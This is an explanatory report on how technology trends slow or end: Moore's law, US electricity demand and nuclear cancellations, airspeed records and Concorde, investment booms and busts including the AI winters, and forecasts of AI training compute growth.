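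Whether this counts as substitution therefore depends on which result is measured. For programs that run one step at a time, clock speed plateaued and other improvements, such as larger on-chip memory, helped only modestly. Substitution was partial in supercomputing. It was full in AI training, since compute kept growing exponentially, although much of that growth came from buying more chips.

### What Moore's law predicted

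Gordon Moore's original claim was about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, but it also makes a defect that ruins the whole chip more likely, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, noted that it had been doubling every year, and predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

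The prediction was about right. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth since 1959 into its causes. Complexity had increased about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from clever design that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore expected chip size and line width to keep improving at the same pace, but thought design could contribute at most another factor of four. He concluded that by the end of the decade, complexity would double only about every two years.

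The decomposition supports that figure fairly well, since 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. A curve fitted to Moore's data would not have shown that one of the three causes was running out.

However, Moore was partly lucky. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, explains that the forecast relied on a new memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which was supposed to use up the last gains from clever design by about 1980. These chips failed because background radiation disturbed them. The slowdown came almost at once, and chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted, but the new doubling time was close to two years.

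### How far Moore's law has slowed

Transistor density now takes more than three years to double, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022). Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed less because chips have become larger, as *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found for graphics processors. Larger chips can hide a slowdown in transistor shrinking for a while, but they cost more to make and are more likely to contain a defect.

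By Moore's original criterion, cost per transistor, the law may have ended long ago. Constantin cites industry estimates that this cost stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and has since risen to levels last seen around 2005. Intel's published figures for its own processors showed the cost still falling, so the date is open to dispute. If the estimates are right, a chip with twice as many transistors now costs at least twice as much, and the continuing gains in AI chip performance per dollar must come largely from using each transistor more effectively.

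Chip factories have also become very expensive. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* put the cost of an advanced factory at more than $10 billion, and single machines at close to $100 million. When the piece appeared, only four companies were still making the most advanced chips.

Gains in energy efficiency have slowed as well. Koomey's law is the observation that computations per unit of energy double about every 18 months. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.4 billion in 2023, a doubling every two and a half years. At Koomey's rate, efficiency would have grown about 100-fold in ten years instead of 15-fold. These figures are for high-precision arithmetic, so they leave out the gains AI chips get from using shorter numbers.

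Even this slower progress beat some expectations. *Green HPC* cites a 2011 projection that a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would need up to 100 megawatts. At the best efficiency of 2023, it would need about 15 megawatts.

These rates are easier to compare as yearly growth:

| Trend | Earlier growth per year | Most recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.6×, until 2003 | Close to 1× |
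| Transistors per dollar | Rising, until 2011 | No growth, by industry estimates |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.4× | Less than 1.26×, as of 2022 |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1.6× | 1.3×, from 2013 to 2023 |

Growth has fallen below 10% a year, the threshold for a plateau, only for clock speed and transistors per dollar. Density and energy efficiency are still growing exponentially, but more slowly than before.

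### The research behind the trend

Moore's law lasted as long as it did because companies spent more and more on research. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year, so each researcher in 2014 contributed only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

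The factor depends on which research counts. It is 8 by Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure for the whole industry, but 352 if only Intel and its competitor AMD are counted, because both companies were tiny or new at the start. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that Moore's law had not slowed by 2014. If it had, productivity fell even further. A more basic objection is that their measure treats going from one million transistors to two million as the same achievement as going from one thousand to two thousand. This is the right measure for finding out what it takes to keep an exponential trend going, but it doesn't show that researchers became less capable.

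The finding means that a forecaster looking at a straight line on a logarithmic chart can miss a rapid increase in the effort behind it. Growth in the transistor count was becoming harder to sustain, which was visible in research budgets but not in the count itself.

### Does computing always find a successor?

The blog HPCDan expresses a common view of this history, that every technology eventually meets a limit and innovation then shifts to other measures of progress. If this pattern were reliable, a limit on one AI input would be little cause for concern.

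Much of the apparent regularity comes from hindsight. Mollick shows that Moore's law was a series of different rules, which referred first to the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, then to the most complex chips, then to memory chips, and later also to processor speed. Moore's 1975 chart had no data points for 1965 to 1968, because no chip from those years came close to what the factories could produce. When his colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the chart for a wider audience in 1977, it looked like a record of uninterrupted growth.

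Progress in chips also looks continuous in hindsight because the failures have been left out. In the 1970s, companies used at least 11 competing families of circuits. One after another turned out to have a flaw that ruled it out for more complex chips, until almost all important products used a single family. Someone choosing a family in 1975 would probably have chosen one that failed.

Hindsight isn't the whole explanation, because an industry that tries 11 approaches has a better chance of finding one that works. The chip industry has repeatedly got past limits that experts expected to stop it. In the late 1970s, many expected that printing circuits with light would stop working by the mid-1980s, and some firms developed expensive replacements, but chip makers still use light today. Constantin considered a scenario in which slow memory would hold back AI so much that GPT-5 would not arrive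 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

A fairer test is to choose the measure before looking at the outcome. Intel's forecasts of 2000 and 2001 allow a small test of this kind. The industry delivered the transistors they predicted, but more than twenty years later it is still far from 10 gigahertz. Parallel chips count as a success only if total operations per second can replace the speed of a single program as the measure. That is reasonable for AI developers, but parallel chips don't help people whose programs can't be divided.

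A successor that arrives in time is likely to be one that already works somewhere. Sutter observed that a new software technology generally needs at least seven years before it is solid enough for wide use. Other companies were already selling two-core processors in 2004, and graphics processors had been drawing images for years before anyone trained large neural networks on them. Stacking transistors in layers also meets this condition, and Constantin thought it could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Computing with light does not, because the channels that carry light are hundreds of nanometres wide, far larger than transistors.

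*There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 paper by Charles Leiserson and colleagues, predicts large gains from better software, algorithms and chip designs, but describes them as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Shrinking transistors made nearly every program faster on a fairly regular schedule. Later gains have gone mainly to tasks that someone had a strong reason to optimise, of which AI is now the most prominent.

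Chip makers also found replacements for failing trends while research budgets were growing over the long run. The switch to multicore processors did follow a slump, but it was short. In September 2004, Intel expected microprocessor sales to pass their previous peak that year, after "three long, hard years". The history of chips has no example of the industry replacing a failing trend during a long collapse in its funding.

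## Why did growth in energy use and flight speed stop?

Electricity use and flight speed stopped growing because higher prices, saturated demand, regulation and lost political support made further growth unattractive. Engineers could have gone much further, whereas chip makers wanted 10-gigahertz processors and could not build them. Power station planners took more than ten years to accept that growth in electricity use had slowed, and they lost billions of dollars.

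### Electricity demand before and after 1973

US electricity consumption grew 8.1% a year in the 1950s and 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1973, according to *Historical Perspective*, part of a National Academies study of electricity and economic growth. At 7% a year, consumption doubles about every ten years. In the ten years after 1973, it grew only 2% a year. Electricity sales did not grow in 1974, which *Growth in the demand for electrical energy in the United States* attributes to price increases and conservation after the Arab oil embargo.

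If growth had continued at 7% a year, the United States would now use about 15 times as much electricity as it does, or twice as much as the whole world uses. Growth had to slow eventually, but no physical limit forced it to slow in 1973. The sunlight falling on the country carries thousands of times as much energy as its power stations deliver.

Prices were one cause. Electricity had been getting cheaper for 40 years, largely because utilities built larger power stations that needed less fuel per kilowatt-hour. By the 1970s, building larger stations had apparently stopped saving fuel, just as fuel became more expensive. The real price of electricity rose only 18% from 1973 to 1983, but customers and utilities were used to it falling.

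Homes were also running out of new uses for electricity. The share of households with a television rose from 13% to 90% in the 1950s, so few were left without one. Air conditioning and electric heating drove much of the growth in the 1960s, but no new use of similar size appeared in the 1970s. Average electricity use per household rose 109% in the 1950s, 83% in the 1960s and 28% in the 1970s.

Electricity use would probably have grown more slowly in percentage terms even without the embargo. From 1947 to 1983, each extra dollar of national output (in 1972 prices) came with about 2.1 extra kilowatt-hours of electricity use. Soon after the war, the economy used an average of only about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per dollar of output, so electricity use grew three times as fast as output. By 1983 the average was 1.57, so the same 2.1 extra kilowatt-hours per dollar would make electricity use grow only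 1.35 times as fast as output. If output grew 3% a year, growth in electricity use would slow from 9% to 4% a year.

*How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* (Ritchie, 2025) shows that US electricity generation rose in a nearly straight line for most of the late 20th century. Consumption plateaued three decades after the break, staying roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). It is now rising again, partly because of AI data centres.

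### Why the forecasts stayed too high

Until 1972 regional groups of utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. They lowered their forecasts after the embargo, but not by enough. Figures from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, show the growth that utilities expected over the following ten years:

| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
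| 1980 | 4.0% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1988 | 2.0% |

On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan, each below the last. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) asked whether forecasters should have done better, and compared their forecasts with those of simple standard models. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests the utilities did not expect the economy to slow. They may also have thought the price increases were temporary, or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. By the early 1990s, however, demand was exceeding the forecasts.

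Errors of this kind affect construction much more than consumption. Suppose a region has 100 power stations and expects demand to grow 7% a year. It will need 97 more in ten years, and since a nuclear plant can take a decade to license and build, it has to order them now. If demand grows only 2% a year, the region will need just 22 more in ten years and won't need all 97 for 34 years. Slower growth in demand can therefore eliminate almost all new orders.

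That is roughly what happened to nuclear power. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, 4 in 1975 and none from 1979 to 1982, according to the EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). That drop easily meets the test for a collapse, even though electricity consumption was still growing. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them.

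The first cancellations were cheap, because construction had begun on only 18 of the 100 reactors. Utilities gave lower demand forecasts as a reason for 52 cancellations, trouble raising money for 44 and regulation for 38, often giving several reasons for the same reactor. The EIA warns that these were not necessarily the true causes, but utilities' finances did worsen. In 1965, Moody's rated the bonds of 89% of a sample of utilities above Baa, the lowest investment grade. In 1980, the share was only 37%. Regulators had also become stricter, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they issued no operating licences for ten months.

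Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) noted that some nuclear plants still produced reliable, cheap electricity, yet it called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

### The Washington default

The most expensive failure was that of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities that set out to build five reactors in the 1970s. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, the forecasts behind the project were circular. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold the region's hydropower, made forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities passed these to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. Agreement between the agency and its customers was therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

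In June 1976 Bonneville warned its customers that it might not be able to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. The next month, 88 utilities signed contracts for the fourth and fifth reactors, but Seattle refused. The city had commissioned an independent study, *Energy 1990*, to settle a lawsuit by an environmental group. *Energy 1990* predicted that people would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace new plants.

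The estimated cost of the five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion by 1981. Besides relying on wrong forecasts, the builders designed the plants while constructing them, so they repeatedly had to redo finished work. They also borrowed to pay interest on earlier loans, and by March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar borrowed for the last two plants went to interest. Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold in four years to pay for the first three, which gave customers another reason to save electricity.

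The Supply System abandoned the last two of its five plants in January 1982, and eventually finished only one of the other three. In June 1983 Washington's highest court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, and two months later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The SEC (1988), the US financial regulator, described it as the largest default on publicly issued securities in American history.

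### How output grew without more energy per person

Energy includes fuel for cars, heating and factories as well as electricity. Americans used about 334 million British thermal units each in 1975 and about 280 million in 2023, although output per person more than doubled. Energy use per person has also fallen in Germany, Japan and Britain since about 2000. The arithmetic is simple:

energy per person = output per person × energy intensity

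Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of economic output. If output per person grows 2% a year and intensity falls 2% a year, energy use per person stays flat.

Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, fell worldwide by 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2010, according to Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*. Power Technology puts the fall at about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.3% a year since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates a fall of 1.8% for 2025, after about 1% in 2024. The world now uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). Total energy use kept rising because output grew faster than intensity fell.

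Energy intensity falls when machines become more efficient or when an economy shifts from energy-intensive goods to services. The second effect was small for American businesses' electricity use, judging by the National Academies' figures. Industry's share of output fell from 38% in 1950 to 31% in 1983. In 1983, industry used 1.80 kilowatt-hours per dollar of output and the commercial sector used 0.60. If both sectors had always used those amounts, the shift towards services would have lowered the average by only 8% in 33 years. The shift looks larger in employment statistics because manufacturing lost more than a quarter of its share of jobs but hardly any of its share of output.

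Changes within manufacturing added to the effect. The six most electricity-intensive industries, which used about six times as much electricity per dollar as the rest, shrank as a share of manufacturing. The rest also cut their electricity use per dollar by about 15% after 1970. Some products have become much more efficient. According to the EIA, a new refrigerator uses less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s, although it is bigger.

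Some of the apparent saving may be energy use that moved abroad. If a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, its energy use falls but the world's doesn't. National figures therefore overstate the decline in energy intensity for countries that have lost much of their heavy industry. But imports can't explain most of the decline. If intensity hadn't fallen since 1975, Americans would now use more than twice as much energy per person. For imports to account for the difference, making them would have to take more energy than the whole country uses at home, and the US trade deficit in goods is only about 4% of output. Intensity has also fallen for the world as a whole, which has no imports.

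Efficiency therefore replaced growth in energy use, but the strict test for substitution also requires output to stay on its old trend, and in the first decade it didn't. Before 1973, electricity use grew about twice as fast as output. Afterwards the two grew at about the same rate, so output growth must have slowed from roughly 3.4% to 2% a year. Substitution was partial, and expensive energy may have been one of several causes of the slowdown.

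### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record is one of Scott Alexander's examples of a trend that did end. It rose through two generations of engines:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | Piston | 204 | – |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 5.2% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 4.4% |
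| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 | 6.3% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |

Propellers lose thrust when their tips move faster than sound, so piston aircraft were close to their limit by 1939. Jet engines took over completely and almost immediately. The SR-71's speed record still stands, and no third kind of engine continued the trend after 1965, although someone who had seen jets take over might have expected one to.

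Jet engines do have a physical limit. Air that a fast aircraft brings almost to rest in its engine heats up according to

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is about −56°C, it reaches 117°C at Mach 2, nearly 390°C at the SR-71's Mach 3.2 and 1,500°C at Mach 6. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine can't survive that.

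Engineers knew ways around this limit. A ramjet uses its forward motion instead of blades to compress air, though it cannot start from a standstill. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, about twice the SR-71's record. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at Mach 9.6 with a scramjet, in which the air stays supersonic as the fuel burns.

Armed forces had paid for most of the earlier speed records, but they no longer needed much faster aircraft. Ballistic missiles could deliver warheads sooner than any bomber, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. The United States reduced its Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, to a research project in 1961.

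### Concorde

Airlines had their own reasons to stop at the speed of ordinary jets. Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last, and flying faster doesn't shorten the journey to the airport. A flight of 5,500 kilometres takes about 6.1 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves about three hours, a second doubling saves an hour and a half, and a third saves 46 minutes.

The fuel needed per passenger, however, rises steeply with speed. Concorde, the British-French airliner that cruised at Mach 2, produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust to stay in the air. Concorde used roughly as much fuel to carry about 100 passengers across the Atlantic as a 747 used to carry about 400.

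Supersonic aircraft also make a loud boom along their whole route. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival to Concorde in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land, which left mainly ocean routes. That year Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde. Only Air France and British Airways flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. Passenger service began in 1976 and ended in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people.

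Engine makers meanwhile worked on turbofans, which waste less energy at ordinary speeds because they push a large amount of air backwards fairly slowly. Ticket prices kept falling while flight times stayed the same. Passengers who cared about cost benefited more from the airline industry spending its research money this way than they would have if it had spent the money on speed.

### What observers could have noticed

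Producers have trouble finding buyers when growth stops being worthwhile, but not when physical limits stop it, because buyers then still want more than producers can deliver. Concorde's makers could see that buyers were scarce in 1973, three years before the first passenger flight and the last speed record. In electricity, the EIA found that utilities' earnings began to decline in 1970, as their operating costs stopped falling. Sales figures also showed that household demand was becoming saturated.

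Nobody could have predicted the date of the oil embargo from these signs, and people looking for similar signs have wrongly announced the end of many trends. The signs would have been more useful for deciding how much to risk on a forecast. Seattle could see that a large share in two reactors was a bad bet without knowing exactly when demand would slow.

Endings of this kind are easier to reverse than physical ones, because prices, tastes and laws can change. American electricity demand is growing again after staying flat for more than a decade. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Price changes can also reduce demand again. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports that, after the 2026 supply crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the IEA concluded that the world's energy use had permanently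 changed.

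## How often do technology investment booms collapse?

About three in four booms in a new technology end with a large fall in share prices, according to the two broadest counts. Yearly investment often falls too, but usually later and sometimes by less, while use of the technology tends to keep growing. Of these changes, a fall in investment would matter most to the growth of AI inputs.

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) separates financial bubbles, in which investors bid shares up far beyond their underlying value, from bubbles in the real economy, in which companies build much more capacity than their customers need. The two usually occur together, but neither has to reduce use of the technology. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch) gives the example of the Radio Corporation of America, whose shares fell 97%, from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932. Yet the proportion of American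 households with a radio rose from 40% in 1930 to 83% in 1940.

### Britain's Railway Mania

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to build, because it gave them the power to force landowners to sell. The mileage that Parliament authorised therefore shows how many serious projects investors were backing. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

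| Year | Miles authorised |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1850 | 8 |

Work on a railway line began about a year after its approval and took several more years, so spending did not peak until 1847. It reached about £44 million that year, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP and half of all investment. Odlyzko compares it to spending over $1 trillion in the American economy of 2009, which is about the same share of GDP.

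Share prices had been falling since 1845. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York & North Midland Railway, which had risen from £50 to £120 but were down to £20 in late 1849. Shares in the London and North Western, in which Charles Darwin had invested, were down about 55% from their peak.

Companies kept building during this slide because stopping would have cost them more. If a line costs £1 million to build and will be worth only £600,000, it isn't worth starting. But once the company has spent £500,000, it makes sense to spend the other £500,000 to get something worth £600,000. In 1850 the industry still invested more than in any year before 1845. But spending had fallen to less than half its peak and stayed low for years, so the slide meets the test for a collapse.

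British railway companies built only about two-thirds of the authorised mileage. The network still grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,100 in 1850, and passenger journeys roughly doubled. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

Odlyzko argues that investors in the 1840s had reliable figures showing that there would not be enough traffic to pay for so many lines. They ignored the figures partly because an earlier railway boom, about half as large, had also ended in a crash in the 1830s. Many of its projects were doing well a few years later, so people concluded that the crash had been a mistake. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the 1830s boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. A fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that companies have built too much. Investors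 also returned after the disaster of the 1840s, and a third boom added about as much track as the second, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

Investment can fall much faster when builders depend on debt. In the United States, bonds paid for more than three quarters of railway construction after the Civil War (Ahamed 2026, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*). Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific line, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railway his depositors' money. His bank failed that September. Within two years, a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had practically stopped. Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back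 by half a decade. Two more booms followed, and each ended in a bust.

### American telecoms, 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid optical fibre across the United States, believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce published this figure as an estimate by UUNET, a large internet carrier. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's figure to a company's white paper, which credited it to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In a later message, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

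Traffic really had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, growing about 100-fold in two years. It then slowed to about one doubling a year, which Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, still called unprecedented. Doubling every 100 days means growing 12.5-fold a year, or about 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic on the main American networks actually grew between 13-fold and 23-fold from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000. Anyone who planned a network around the 100-day figure in 1996 would have overestimated traffic in 2000 by a factor of more than 1,000.

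Several companies built national networks at the same time, and new equipment multiplied the capacity of each glass strand by sending many colours of light through it. By most estimates, less than a tenth of the country's long-distance fibre was in use in the early 2000s. The waste was smaller than this implies, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. Even so, Odlyzko counts the long-distance networks, which cost around $100 billion, as one of the two biggest real investment disasters of the internet bubble.

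The Nasdaq share index fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and Goldfarb and Kirsch note that it did not recover in inflation-adjusted terms until 2018. Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, lost about 99% of its market value. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. American telecom companies' annual capital spending fell less than these share prices, from about $120 billion in 2000 to about half that in 2003. That drop is close to the cut-off for a collapse, and spending did not regain its peak in the following decade.

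Internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year until about 2002, then grew by 50 to 60% a year for the rest of the decade. Companies that needed capacity could buy unused fibre cheaply. *The bubble triangle* argues more generally that bubbles can pay for useful technology that a fully efficient market would not have financed to the same extent. Odlyzko credits the British railway mania of the 1840s with giving the country a very useful national network. In both cases, the networks benefited their users, but the investors who had paid for them lost money.

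### The AI winters

AI research has had two funding collapses, known as AI winters. Governments provided much of the money, so a few officials could cut it even if share prices had not fallen.

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of AI research had achieved the major impact its supporters had promised. The council withdrew most of its support, and substantial research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Large-scale funding returned ten years later with the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in advanced computing that included AI.

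The AI winter of the 1970s was milder in the United States. In 1976 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, let a five-year, $15 million speech recognition programme end without a successor. One of the programme's systems, Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words, and later speech recognisers used its method of searching through possible sentences. The main American professional group for AI researchers kept gaining members throughout the decade.

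In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply handwritten rules based on interviews with specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines was worth about half a billion dollars a year until 1987, when it collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs. DARPA had lost faith in expert systems and cut its AI funding by roughly a third between 1987 and 1989.

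By the cut-offs used for other inputs, only Lisp machines clearly collapsed, and ordinary computers replaced them. A cut of a third is painful for a research group, but it is less than half. Companies kept using expert systems for tasks such as approving credit card purchases, although they often stopped calling them AI. Research on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, also continued on small budgets. By the late 1990s, a Bell Labs system was reading more than 10% of the cheques written in the United States.

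### Counting the booms

These episodes are famous partly because they ended badly, so they can't show how often booms end badly. Estimating that requires a list of technologies chosen without regard to how their booms ended.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* examines 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and finds that in 73% of cases there was a bubble, meaning that shares of the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly and then fell. With only 51 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. But a bubble in this sense need not be a disaster for investors, since those who held the shares from its start to its end still earned more than a normal return on average.

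William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required physical construction, such as those in railways and power stations. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, according to *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026). The busts include those of British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

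The full analysis appeared in an investment publication, whose readers pay for views on when to buy and sell. This doesn't invalidate the analysis, but the result depends on many judgements about what counts as a boom or a bust. Busts are probably also overrepresented in historical records, because bankruptcies and angry shareholders are better documented than steady construction. If Gildea missed 100 build-outs that ended quietly, the true rate would be 50% instead of 75%. The median fall of 58% covers only the busts, so it overstates the typical fall after a boom. It is also measured from the peak, which nobody can identify until prices have fallen.

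A fairer test for an investor is to identify booms using only information available at the time. Between 1926 and 2014, there were 40 cases in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled in two years and also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more. Others kept rising, as health care shares did after doubling between 1976 and 1978, and average returns after such a rise were not unusually low. A steep rise therefore makes a crash much more likely, but betting against every boom would not have reliably made money. Deutsche Bank analysts looked for other warning signs in earlier technology cycles, including high valuations and a market dominated by a few companies. Werther (2026) reports in *Achtung* that they found a sharp fall was more likely when more of the signs were present.

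All these rates mainly concern share prices. Yearly investment probably collapses less often, since telecom spending only just reached the cut-off after one of the worst crashes on record. Three in four is therefore too high a starting estimate for a collapse in investment, even before allowing for the missing quiet booms.

### Why some technologies have bubbles and others don't

Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, some of which had bubbles while others, such as polyester and the laser, did not. They took the list from research on long-term economic cycles, so they didn't choose the cases for their bubbles. It does leave out technologies that looked important at the time and came to nothing. They identify four factors that make a bubble more likely:

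- Uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from receivers or from transmitters. The telephone had less of this uncertainty once the US Supreme Court had upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents.
- Pure-play firms, whose success depends almost entirely on the new technology and whose shares the public can buy.
- Narratives that lead many investors to the same conclusion. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public for the first time.
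- Novice investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

Their best illustration is the electric arc light that Charles Brush demonstrated in Cleveland in 1879. A small group of wealthy local businessmen financed his company, and they rarely traded its shares, so Cleveland had no bubble. In London, small investors could trade shares easily and had up to two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and the crash began that May.

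Unlike the railway and telecom busts, the London crash may also have slowed adoption of the technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had electric light. They also blame a restrictive law that the gas companies supported, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the crash caused.

The theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and a clear narrative accompanied it, and then list novices and narratives among the causes of bubbles. Pure-play firms are also close to a requirement, because the public can't speculate on a technology without shares to buy. A better test is whether the factors predict which technologies will have a boom and bust of any kind. Goldfarb and Kirsch partly ran this test by settling their framework before applying it to 30 more recent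 technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

The four factors are also a better guide to share prices than to investment. American utilities cancelled their reactors because demand was growing more slowly and money was harder to raise, not because novice investors panicked. To judge whether construction will stop, it helps more to know how much of the money is borrowed, how much of the work is already under way, and whether paying customers are arriving as fast as the builders expected.

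## Will the growth of AI compute level off, and when?

Training compute will probably start to grow more slowly between 2027 and 2030, because training runs can't keep getting longer and the largest ones need a growing share of the world's AI chips. Total compute is less likely to level off soon, because chips improve so quickly that companies' capacity would keep growing for years even if their spending stayed flat.

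### Past forecasts

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5× a year and more than 300,000-fold in total. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out the dates. They multiplied the compute on OpenAI's trend line by the price of renting Google's AI chips, and compared the result with some famously expensive projects:

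| Cost | Amount | Date when one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | – | June 2026 |

Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

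The growth of AI compute had already slowed sharply by 2021. The blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3 in 2020, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

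Growth of 11.5× a year did prove unsustainable, but compute kept growing 4× to 5× a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute of the largest known training run increased about 1,600-fold. Lohn and Musser had expected researchers to shift partly from adding compute to improving algorithms and building more specialised systems. Their calculation was a good way to find the latest date by which a trend must break, but it couldn't show how fast compute would grow afterwards.

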